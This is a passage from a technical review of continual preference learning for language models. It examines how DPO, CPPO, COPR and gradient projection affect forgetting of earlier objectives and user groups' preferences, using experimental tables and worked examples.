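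| Earlier objective, then later one | Margin change, later objective alone | Margin change, in sequence | Accuracy change, alone | Accuracy change, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | −0.362 | −0.218 | −8.9 | −5.6 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | −0.508 | −0.503 | −11.9 | −10.7 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | −0.363 | −0.273 | −4.7 | −6.0 |
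| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | −0.005 | −0.205 | +1.2 | −9.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | +1.318 | +2.859 | +23.5 | +0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | +0.761 | +0.608 | +1.4 | −9.9 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honesty | +6.152 | +6.919 | +35.8 | +2.7 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction-following | +7.471 | +7.783 | +34.3 | +1.7 |

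All changes are in the earlier objective. The margins move in the same direction in all eight rows, often by similar amounts. Harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin by 0.508 in a model that had never trained on helpfulness and by 0.503 in one that had just done so. Most of the largest loss in the experiment therefore seems to come from the harmlessness data rather than from forgetting earlier helpfulness training. If so, a method that protects the helpfulness margin will also have to limit what the model learns from the harmlessness data.

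HelpSteer2's coherence is the exception. Verbosity training alone did not change it, but verbosity training after the model had learned coherence lowered its margin by 0.205 and its accuracy by 9 points, which does look like erasure.

The same figures are also relevant to training order. If each dataset changes the margins by about the same amount whichever model training starts from, the margin after two stages should be roughly the sum of the margins from two separate single-stage runs, in either order, as the additive formula for a moving reference predicts in the ideal case.

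| Objective | Sum of the two single-stage margins | Actual, when trained first | Actual, when trained second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
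| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

All sixteen actual margins are within 27% of the sum. The two training orders in HH-RLHF end with similar accuracy: 57.8% on helpfulness and 61.4% on harmlessness in one order, and 55.4% and 59.7% in the other. The falls of 68.8% and 23.6% are therefore not a good reason to train on harmlessness first. The agreement between the margins and the sum doesn't quite confirm the ideal-case formula, because these runs made a single pass and probably stopped well short of the minimum. Any network that responds similarly to a modest amount of training from nearby starting points would give the same sums.

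If the pattern held for groups of users, the company with American, Indian and medical raters could train the base model once on each group's comparisons, test each resulting model on the other groups' held-out comparisons, and use the scores to roughly forecast the results of every training order. Three groups can be ordered in six ways and ten groups in more than three million, but ten groups would need only ten of these training runs.

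There are good reasons not to rely on this pattern yet. All eight runs used one random seed, so nobody knows how much the figures would change if the training were repeated, and a value of −0.005 could easily change sign. The two rows within each dataset have the same sign, so the number of independent tests is closer to four than eight, and four random guesses would all be right one time in sixteen. Nobody planned the comparison before seeing the data. On accuracy, the direction agrees in only six of the eight rows. Accuracy is a poor measure of small effects near the base model, since every comparison starts at zero and even a tiny change counts as a full win or loss, but the two disagreements include the two largest falls in accuracy outside HH-RLHF's helpfulness. A developer who took the single-run results for coherence or for PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness as a sign of safety would have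 missed a loss of 9 or 10 points.

### Which comparisons change

To see where the losses occurred, Bhandari and colleagues followed each test comparison from stage 1 to stage 2. They used a different measure, the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This measure doesn't use a base model.

Many comparisons improved even where the overall loss was large. After harmlessness training, 39.3% of the helpfulness comparisons had a higher margin than before. In the reverse order, 47.5% of the harmlessness comparisons did, as did about 80% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback.

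The researchers then sorted the comparisons into quarters by their margin after stage 1, with the top quarter holding those the model was already most confident about. Harmlessness training left the bottom quarter of helpfulness comparisons unchanged on average and lowered the top quarter by 0.093. The top quarter also changed most in UltraFeedback, where instruction-following comparisons gained 0.805 in the top quarter and 0.106 in the bottom one. PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness comparisons gained more in each successive quarter, from 0.032 in the bottom to 0.151 in the top. HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons were the exception, losing the most in the bottom quarter.

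The model can lose a good deal of margin on confident comparisons and still favour the right response, so a loss there is less serious than it sounds. Some of the loss may also come from sorting the comparisons by their margins after stage 1. The highest margins include those on which that training run happened to do unusually well, and almost any further training would tend to bring them back towards the average. This can't explain the results on UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF, where margins in the top quarter grew.

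In one run, the result also depended on the measure. After coherence training, the verbosity margin relative to the base model fell by 6.7% and accuracy fell by 6 points. By the per-token measure, however, 60.9% of the same comparisons improved, and the average did too. The first measure sums log-probabilities over the whole response, while the second averages them, so the two can disagree when the preferred responses are long, as they presumably are in verbosity data. A company that wants to know whether its American raters are worse off should probably check more than one measure and read actual replies.

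### Do the two objectives pull against each other?

A model may lose earlier preferences because the old and new objectives require opposite changes to the same weights. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by comparing the gradients of the two objectives during stage 2. The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and training steps the other way. They computed one gradient for the current objective and one for the earlier objective, then took the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of −1 would mean that every step towards the new objective is a step away from the old one, and +1 would mean that each step helps both.

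The average cosines for the eight runs lay between −0.007 and +0.028, close to the value of 0 for a right angle. The researchers conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, and suggest drift, a much stronger signal from one objective, or the absence of the earlier data as possible explanations. They call this evidence suggestive because they measured only the adapter's weights and computed the gradient for the earlier objective from one fixed batch of comparisons.

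The gradient cosines may be too weak to count even as suggestive evidence. For UltraFeedback they were +0.004 and −0.001, about as close to zero as for HH-RLHF, even though each UltraFeedback objective greatly improved the other. Since the cosines were about the same for large gains and large losses, they can't do much to explain either. Noise is a likely reason they were so close to zero. Memory limits kept the fixed batch small, and the gradient from a small batch mostly reflects the peculiarities of those few comparisons, which dilutes any shared direction.

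A small cosine can also do real damage. For one plain gradient step of size $\eta$, the earlier objective's loss changes by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{earlier}} \approx -\eta\,\|g_{\text{later}}\|\,\|g_{\text{earlier}}\|\cos\phi$$

where $g_{\text{later}}$ and $g_{\text{earlier}}$ are the two gradients and $\phi$ is the angle between them. A slightly negative cosine raises the earlier loss a little at each step, and HH-RLHF's second stage had about 281 steps. Two random directions among the adapter's 84 million weights would typically have a cosine of around 0.0001, so −0.007 is small but not obviously nothing. The single-stage results point the same way. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin even from the base model, so to a first approximation its steps, taken together, must have gone partly against helpfulness.

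In their second check, the researchers compared the weights themselves. Stage 2 moved the adapter by 4.5% to 16.1% of its length after stage 1, again at nearly a right angle, and they read this as a sideways movement instead of a reversal of stage 1. The distance doesn't predict damage, since the largest movements were in UltraFeedback, where nothing was lost. The angle is also a problem, because an adapter of this kind normally starts with half of its matrices at random values and the other half at zero. With the usual software defaults, the random values in an adapter of this size have a length of about 48.9 before any training, and the lengths after stage 1 were between 48.8 and 49.4 in all eight runs. The angle was therefore measured almost entirely against the random starting values, not against what the model had learned. Subtracting those values first would give a proper test.

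A model can lose an earlier preference even when the gradients from later training don't oppose it. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests how well safety training survives three later tasks in all six orders. It cites work by Qi and colleagues, who argue that safety training is fragile because its effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Later training on harmless data can easily change those tokens.

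### Forgetting in ordinary post-training

The losses in these experiments are milder than the term "catastrophic forgetting", common in the older literature, suggests. A much larger study of knowledge instead of preferences also found mostly moderate losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to compare almost 30 trained models with the versions they started from. It counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and wrongly after, and as gained if the reverse happened.

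Lucky guesses produce some of these flips, so the researchers subtract the number that guessing would explain. For forgetting on questions with $k$ options this is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}\big)$$

where $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model got right by luck, and the second is the chance of missing them later. With four options and accuracies of 80% and 70%, guessing accounts for 2 points.

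| Training | Questions forgotten (%) | Questions gained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model, QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Light reasoning training of a tuned model, s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Heavy mathematics training of a tuned model, OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Larger models mostly forgot less. OpenMath2, the worst case in the table, started from a model that could truly answer 54.5% of the questions and lost more than half of those. For the other models, gains exceeded losses, so average accuracy rose even though each lost between 4% and 11% of the questions.

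Part of the measured forgetting was a change in answer format rather than a loss of knowledge. Some models trained on code gave a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a program. Tests of preferences face a similar risk, since a change in style can be mistaken for a change in preference. Harmon and colleagues also found that averaging the weights from before and after training didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

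None of this transfers directly to preferences. The study's "Culture" category, which had some of the heaviest losses, consists of two tasks about sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence of how well a model serves people in different countries. The study also groups supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate given replies) with reinforcement learning, because the two behaved alike, and it doesn't isolate DPO. It instead cites earlier work by Fernando and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%.

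A commercial example comes closer to changing whose values a model follows. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the publisher Thomson Reuters adapted open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. To make the models more balanced on politically contested topics, the team first edited the weights and then ran one pass of DPO on pairs in which the preferred reply followed a written constitution. The realigned models, called Snowdon, gained roughly 75 points on a 100-point test of balance and stayed within a point of their original general capability. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 points.

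Other tests of the large model look less reassuring. After realignment, its score in adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, fell from 95.9 to 78.8, and its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2. The first set of tests ran the model without reasoning and the second with it, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. The final Thomson model, after further training on 200 billion tokens, recovered most of both losses and scored 97.3 on political neutrality, against 85.3 for Snowdon and 51.5 for the original. These results aren't good evidence that new values can survive later training, because the team applied constitutions at more than one stage. The team's DPO loss also included a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply, as supervised fine-tuning does, so it is impossible to tell how much either method contributed to the changes.

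### The missing experiment: real groups in sequence

There seems to be no published experiment that trains one model on comparisons from one real group after another, such as the PRISM participants, the respondents to national opinion surveys, or raters in different countries, though one may exist outside the preprint literature. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the interaction between preference learning and continual learning "largely unexplored". Researchers have tested sequences of tasks rather than user groups, like the six alignment tasks in *LifeAlign* (2025).

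*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. Liberal feedback produced higher scores for emotional awareness than conservative feedback (a pooled effect of 0.049), and women's feedback produced less toxic replies than men's (0.035). The differences were consistent across seven model architectures, and training for one of these qualities had no significant side effects on the other. Forecasting the effects of sequential training would require single-stage runs like these, but a small difference between two trained models doesn't show how far either moved from its starting point or how well it fits the other group's choices.

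*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) turned the survey answers of 13 demographic groups into training examples, keeping only questions on which the most common answer differed among the groups being compared. Each group's model was trained from the same base, so no model learned one group's preferences after another's. Training a single model on several of these datasets in turn would create the direct conflict that helpfulness and harmlessness data lack.

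There is also evidence that later training can hurt some groups more than others, even when it doesn't use any group's feedback. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) trained a model to recognise toxic or biased statements and then trained it on general question-answering. Accuracy fell unevenly across the demographic groups the statements described. Of 13 groups, the five with the most forgetting included Muslims, Jews and Native Americans. Although these groups were the subjects of the test items rather than the sources of feedback, the result is a reason to test each group separately after every update, including updates that seem unrelated to any group.

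A proper experiment would need both training orders, several seeds, a joint retraining run as a baseline, and some response pairs that both groups had judged. The PRISM dataset could supply much of this. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that it has census-representative samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, and that each person rated up to four responses in the opening turn of a conversation. Four ratings yield six comparisons, so one opening turn per person would give up to 1,800 comparisons per country, nearly as many as the 1,878 that Bhandari and colleagues used for coherence. But the participants wrote their own prompts, so people in the two countries rarely judged the same responses, and the data would be better for measuring avoidable loss than conflict.

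## Trials of methods that hold the new policy near earlier ones

The losses that Bhandari and colleagues measured came from plain DPO, which trains each stage on the new comparisons alone. One family of remedies adds terms to the training loss that keep the policy close to its predecessors. At stage $t$, such a loss has the general form

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta; D_t) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta;\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{t-1}) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta; R)$$

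The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ fits the new comparisons, through DPO or a reward model. The penalty $\Omega$ grows as the policy moves further from earlier policies, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ fits a store $R$ of earlier comparisons. A developer sets the strengths $\lambda$ and $\mu$, either of which can be zero.

### What the extra terms cost

A penalty can act on the model's weights or on its outputs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known method from 2017, acts on the weights:

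$$\Omega = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how much performance on the earlier data depends on weight $i$. The developer has to store the old value and $F_i$ for every weight, which takes about 28 GB at 16-bit precision for a model with 7 billion weights.

A penalty on outputs compares the probabilities that the old and new policies give to every token in the vocabulary at each position, so the developer must keep the old policy and run it once on each training response. Storing all the results can take a lot of memory. For a batch of 512 summaries of up to 50 tokens each, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this means storing up to 1.28 billion probabilities. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) stores only the probability of the token that appears at each position, which cuts the number to 25,600.

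Replaying old comparisons often takes less storage than using a penalty. A store of 2,500 comparisons at a few kilobytes each takes roughly 10 MB, far less than the 28 GB for EWC. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rate the storage needs of replay as high and those of penalties as low, which is reasonable when the old data is a huge pre-training corpus. Neither approach slows the finished model down.

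Both also take much less compute than joint retraining over many stages. With ten stages of equal size, retraining from the start each time processes $1+2+\dots+10 = 55$ stages' worth of data. Training on the new data plus a replayed 5% of the data from each earlier stage processes 12.25 stages' worth.

### How CPPO weights each response

CPPO (continual proximal policy optimisation) modifies PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. Zhang, Lei and colleagues based CPPO on the idea that a policy needs to retain only the behaviour of its predecessor that earns high rewards.

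Suppose the company has trained its model on the American raters' comparisons, and the model now usually gives a secular reply to "I'm struggling with a loss". The company updates its reward model on the Indian raters' comparisons and starts stage 2. The policy generates a batch of responses to the new prompts, and the reward model scores them. CPPO then computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch, and of the probabilities that the policy gave to the responses. A value counts as high if it lies more than 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and as low if it lies more than 0.85 below. These labels determine how much each response counts for learning and for retention:

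| Probability | Reward | Name in the paper | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High-performance | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| High | Low | Overfitting | Above 1 | Below 1 |
| Low | High | High-variance | Above 1 | Below 1 |
| Low | Low | Noisy | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Either one in between | | Normal | 1 | 1 |

The reasoning is that the policy should unlearn frequent responses with low rewards, so the penalty should not preserve them. Rare responses with high rewards should become more common, which a strong retention penalty would prevent. Learning from rare responses with low rewards risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

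The weights enter the objective that training maximises, averaged over tokens $i$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\,w_{\text{learn}}\,L_i^{\text{clip}} - w_{\text{keep}}\,(\log \pi_\theta(x_i) - \log \pi_{t-1}(x_i))^2 - c\,L_i^{\text{value}}\,\big]$$

$$L_i^{\text{clip}} = \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The advantage $A_i$ is how much better the outcome was than expected, and $\rho_i$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping ensures that moving $\rho_i$ more than $\epsilon$ (0.2 here) from 1 in the direction the advantage favours doesn't improve the objective further. $L_i^{\text{value}}$, with coefficient $c$, trains a helper network that predicts the expected reward.

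Now take one secular reply, with invented numbers. Its probability is 0.57, in a batch with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its reward is 0.81, against a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. It is therefore a high-probability, low-reward response, and the simpler version of CPPO gives it the weights

$$w_{\text{learn}} = \min\Big(2.5,\ \frac{0.57-0.40}{0.85\times 0.10}\Big) = 2.0 \qquad w_{\text{keep}} = \max\Big(0.5,\ 2 + \frac{0.81-2.0}{0.85\times 1.0}\Big) = 0.6$$

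If the advantage is −1 and training has already lowered a token's probability to 0.9 of its old value, the learning term pushes the token's log-probability down with a strength of $2.0 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. The retention term pulls it up with a strength of $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.105 = 0.13$, so the ratio is 14 to 1. With both weights at 1, the ratio would be about 4 to 1. A coefficient on the whole retention term would change both ratios by the same factor.

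For rare responses with high rewards, the formulas printed in the paper give a negative learning weight and a retention weight of at least 3, the opposite of the rule in the table. This is presumably a misprint, since swapping probability and reward in those two formulas would fix it. A second version of CPPO replaces the fixed formulas with two numbers per response, which it fits by gradient descent for each batch so that the weights follow the table and stay near 1 on average. With the smallest model, this took about 8 seconds per batch, compared with 400 seconds for generating the responses.

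### CPPO's results

The main trial used Reddit posts and human choices between summaries of them. Stage 1 covered posts from a relationships forum, and stage 2 covered 28 other categories, such as books, travel and cooking. The researchers trained the small version of GPT-2 and assumed that the stage 1 data was no longer available in stage 2. A larger reward model, trained on comparisons from both stages, scored the results.

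| Training | Stage 1 posts, after stage 1 | All posts, after stage 2 | Loss on stage 1 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in both stages | 2.629 | 2.612 | 0.080 |
| Joint retraining with PPO | 2.629 | 2.666 | 0.061 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.833 | 2.801 | 0.040 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.180 | 3.207 | −0.161 |

CPPO beat joint retraining with PPO by 0.54 points, and its score on the stage 1 posts improved. But it was already 0.55 points ahead after stage 1, when there was nothing to forget, so its final lead seems to come mostly from being a better reinforcement-learning algorithm. The trial did not include joint retraining with CPPO, which would help test this. Joint retraining with PPO lost 0.061 points on the stage 1 posts even though it trained on all the data, so a loss of that size probably reflects PPO's instability rather than forgetting.

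The weights helped retention. With the retention weight fixed at 1 for every response, the model lost 0.051 points on the stage 1 posts instead of gaining 0.161. With no retention term, it lost 0.142.

The reward model can also lose accuracy on earlier preferences. After stage 2, its accuracy on stage 1 comparisons had fallen from 74.4% to 69.7%, or to 72.0% when it was trained with memory aware synapses (MAS), a weight penalty similar to EWC. CPPO uses the reward model trained with MAS, but training the policy cannot recover a preference that the reward model has lost.

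People rated summaries of 100 posts, this time from the larger GPT-2 XL, and gave CPPO an average of 4.73, compared with 4.37 for PPO and 4.90 for human-written summaries. The scoring model, by contrast, had rated even the small CPPO model's summaries above the human-written ones (3.207 against 2.903). According to the paper, very long training raises the reward while the summaries get worse.

A second trial came closer to testing feedback from different user groups, using comparisons from 18 Reddit forums, including ones on law, baking, philosophy and veterinary questions. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained a reward model on each forum and tested it on all the others. They used the results to arrange the forums in three stages, so that a reward model from one stage would do badly on another. With Llama-7B, CPPO ended with an average score of 0.890 out of 1, compared with 0.879 for joint retraining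 and 0.874 for PPO. The standard deviations were around 0.04 over three random seeds, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

### How COPR builds and keeps its targets

Several of the same researchers also developed COPR (continual optimal policy regularisation), which needs no reinforcement learning. Zhang, Gui and colleagues first circulated it in 2023 as COPF, which stored 1% of the old data. A 2024 preprint added adaptive weights for the earlier stages, and the version published in 2025 changed the reward and the fitting loss. The steps below follow the published version.

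COPR starts from a prompt and a set $Y$ of responses that people have ranked. The best policy for stage $t$ has the same form as in DPO, with the previous policy as the reference. COPR considers only the relative probabilities of the responses in $Y$, which cancels the constant $Z(x)$:

$$P_t^*(y\mid Y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'\in Y}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(y')/\beta\big)}$$

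This is the target. The rewards come directly from the ranking, without a reward model. If $y_1$ is the worst of $J$ responses and $y_J$ the best, then

$$r(y_j) = s\,\frac{2j-J-1}{J-1}$$

so the rewards run in equal steps from $-s$ to $+s$. Zhang, Gui and colleagues justify the equal steps by showing that a reward model's scores are roughly linear in rank early in its training. They draw $s$ at random between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/3 for two responses and 1/2 for three.

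Here is an invented example with three replies, $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Reply | Relative probability under the previous policy | Reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.20 | +0.5 | 0.53 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Worst | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.18 |

The best reply's probability is multiplied by $e^1$ and the worst one's by $e^{-1}$, and dividing by the total gives the last column.

Training then minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's relative probabilities $P_\theta$ and the target:

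$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{fit}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\,\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid Y) - \log P_t^*(y\mid Y)\big]^2$$

The two preprints used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which weights each response by its current probability, so a good response that the model rarely gives would hardly affect training. COPR also adds an ordinary imitation loss on the best response. Without this loss, the policy could match the relative probabilities while making all the ranked responses less likely.

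Unlike DPO with a single verdict per pair, this loss has a minimum at a finite gap. For two responses, the target moves the log-odds by $2s/\beta$, which is at most $2/\beta$. A unanimous group therefore can't push the policy to certainty in one stage, though the effects of several stages can add up.

To protect earlier groups, COPR stores a sample $R_i$ of the comparisons from each stage $i$, together with their target values. In later stages it imposes the constraint

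$$C_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim R_i}\,\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid Y) - \log P_i^*(y\mid Y)\big]^2 - d_i \le 0$$

where $d_i$ is the policy's misfit to the old targets at the start of the new stage. On average, then, the policy should fit each earlier stage's stored targets no worse than it did before the update.

Each constraint has its own weight $\lambda_i$. The policy takes a step to reduce $\mathcal{J}_{\text{fit}}$, the imitation loss and $\sum_i \lambda_i C_i$, all divided by $1+\sum_i\lambda_i$. The weights themselves then change:

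$$\ln\lambda_i \leftarrow \ln\lambda_i + \eta_\lambda\,\lambda_i\,C_i(\theta)$$

with $\eta_\lambda$ as the step size. When the policy drifts from stage $i$'s targets, $C_i$ becomes positive and $\lambda_i$ grows. When the fit is better than at the start of the stage, $\lambda_i$ shrinks and leaves more room for the new data.

### COPR's results

In the main trial, Zhang, Gui and colleagues trained Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions from HH-RLHF (35,200 training examples), summarising Reddit posts (14,800), and completing film reviews in a positive tone (24,900). They gave DPO and several other baselines a 5% replay store, and scored each task from 0 to 1 with a separate automatic scorer.

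| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Mean forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint retraining (reinforcement learning) | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | 0.031 |
| Imitation training with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.013 |

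COPR closed about 70% of the gap between DPO with replay and joint retraining. The remaining gap of 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between retraining runs, which had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07. Imitation training with EWC led to less forgetting than COPR but also less learning, so a low forgetting score is not enough to recommend a method.

CPPO did worse here than in its own paper. The researchers attribute this to its reward model, because MAS protects old preferences poorly when the tasks differ this much. On the three groups of Reddit forums, CPPO still scored 0.890, compared with 0.877 for COPR and 0.858 for DPO and replay. The comparison across tasks is also a little unfair to CPPO, which was designed to work without stored comparisons. An independent check would be more informative, because CPPO and COPR share a lead author. *LifeAlign* (2025) adds another comparison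 with this family of methods.

Removing the constraints from COPR lowered the average from 0.778 to 0.712 and raised forgetting to 0.056. Replacing them with ordinary replay gave an average of 0.752. Keeping the constraints but fixing their weights at 1 gave 0.759, almost the same as DPO with replay, so the adaptive weights account for most of COPR's lead over DPO.

COPR also produced more varied text than DPO with replay. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.661 for COPR, 0.419 for DPO with replay and 0.686 for human writing. DPO kept widening the probability gap on the replayed pairs during training, whereas COPR has a fixed target for them. GPT-4 and human raters scored the responses for relevance, helpfulness, correctness, coherence and safety, and generally favoured COPR. But the human raters revised GPT-4's ratings instead of starting from scratch, so the two sets of ratings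 aren't independent evidence.

The 2024 preprint tested how task order and memory size affect the earlier form of the method. Zhang, Gui and colleagues tried four of the six possible orders and got final averages between 0.762 and 0.784, which they describe as minimal variation. That 0.022 range is larger than the earlier form's 0.016 lead over DPO with replay. Mean forgetting ranged from 0.027 to 0.049.

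| Share of old data stored | Final average | Mean forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | 0.041 |
| 2% | 0.778 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.784 | 0.019 |

COPR needs little stored data to achieve a good average score, but it forgot twice as much with the smallest store as with the largest. The choice of base model affected the average score more than training order or the amount of stored data did, with averages ranging from 0.751 for GPT-J to 0.796 for Llama 2.

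### Would this work for groups that disagree?

None of these trials contains a clear case of two groups judging the same responses in opposite ways. In COPR's main sequence, the policy can tell the task from the prompt, because a request to summarise a post looks nothing like half a film review. One policy can therefore do both well, just as a policy that sees group labels can serve both groups. Joint retraining scored best on all three tasks, which also suggests that the tasks hardly conflict. The trials show that these methods reduce avoidable loss, but not how they handle conflict between groups.

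The test on Reddit forums is the closest either team came to an answer, because the team that ran it chose stages for poor transfer. But a question's topic, such as a sick dog, still reveals which forum it came from. There was also little forgetting to prevent, since plain PPO lost only 0.020 points. The scoring model's developers trained it on all 18 forums together, and it gives a response the same score whoever the reader is. It therefore could not have detected a change that pleased one group and disappointed another.

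Neither method has a principled way to resolve a conflict between groups, and they would probably resolve it differently. In the worked example, the secular reply is frequent and earns a low reward from a model trained on the Indian raters' choices. CPPO therefore labels it "overfitting", learns faster from it and weakens the retention penalty on it. That makes sense for a clumsy summary, which is bad by anyone's standards, but the secular reply is what the American raters asked for. The religious reply is rare and earns a high reward, so the weights CPPO gives it also favour the new group. The retention penalty covers only responses to the new stage's prompts, so it also does little to preserve American preferences on other subjects.

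COPR could do the reverse. Suppose that most of the stored American comparisons conflict with the new ones and that the policy fitted their targets exactly when stage 2 began. Any move towards the Indian raters then violates the constraint, so $\lambda$ rises for as long as the policy stays away from the American targets. If $a$ and $b$ are the log-odds of the American and Indian targets for a pair, the policy settles at roughly

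$$\frac{b+\lambda a}{1+\lambda}$$

This point is halfway between the two groups' targets at $\lambda = 1$ and nine-tenths of the way back to the American target at $\lambda = 9$. The balance between the groups would then depend on the step size and on when training stops. The result may be different again if only a few of the stored comparisons conflict, because the constraint applies to the average over all stored comparisons. A better fit on the undisputed comparisons can offset a worse fit on the disputed ones, so the policy may fit the Americans' preferences less well on the questions where the groups differ.

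These methods face a further difficulty when people change their minds. Zhang, Lei and colleagues motivate CPPO with the COVID-19 pandemic, during which government policies and public views shifted, and want a model that keeps up with such changes. But their stated goal is to maximise the total reward over all stages, including those with outdated preferences. CPPO may adapt better than would be expected from that goal, since it protects only what the current reward model still scores highly. COPR's stored targets don't change, so the developer would have to remove the outdated ones by hand.

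### Keeping earlier users' comparisons

Replay also requires a company to keep data that it may have promised to delete. The COPR papers mostly respond that the store can be small. Each stored example needs only a few extra numbers for its targets, and a 1% store still gives a decent average result. But the company must also keep the full text of the prompts and responses, because the policy has to compute its own probabilities for the stored responses. In the trial, 1% of the HH-RLHF training set is 352 examples. If those came from users whose consent had expired, keeping them would be no more acceptable than keeping 35,200. The 2023 preprint's privacy objection to joint retraining therefore also applies to its own store. Chen and colleagues regard the privacy problem of replay as unresolved.

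CPPO avoids the objection more directly, because it carries earlier preferences only in the previous policy and the updated reward model. The company that has deleted its American comparisons can still use CPPO or a weight penalty such as EWC, but COPR loses the constraints it depends on. A company could instead fill COPR's store with comparisons from raters who agree to long-term storage. However, those raters may not be typical of their group, and the constraint would protect their preferences but not necessarily everyone else's.

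## Trials of methods that keep each update apart from the others

CPPO and COPR limit how far a new stage moves the policy. Other methods restrict where the changes are made, which should reduce the harm to earlier behaviour. Some change the weights only in directions that earlier behaviour doesn't depend on, and others put the changes in a separate part of the system that runs only when they apply.

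### Gradient projection

The most direct approach corrects each training step. *HPSv3++* (2026) does this for a reward model that scores computer-generated images. An earlier version had learned from people's choices between images from older generators. The team wanted to train the model on choices between images from a newer generator, Qwen-Image, without losing what it had already learned.

Each step computes one gradient, $g$, from a batch of new comparisons and another, $g_{\text{old}}$, from a batch of old ones. If their inner product is positive, a step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one, and training uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise it uses

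$$g' = g - k\,g_{\text{old}}, \qquad k = \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}$$

which removes the part of the new gradient that would raise the old loss.

Suppose a hypothetical model has two weights, with $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 2)$ and $g = (2, -2)$. The inner product is $2 - 4 = -2$, so the gradients conflict. The projected gradient is $(2,-2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(1,2) = (2.4, -1.2)$, which is at a right angle to $g_{\text{old}}$. With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary step would lower the new loss by about 0.80 and raise the old one by about 0.20. The projected step lowers the new loss by about 0.72 and, to a first approximation, leaves the old one unchanged. Protecting the old comparisons therefore reduces progress on the new ones by a tenth. In general, the fractional reduction is $\cos^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients.

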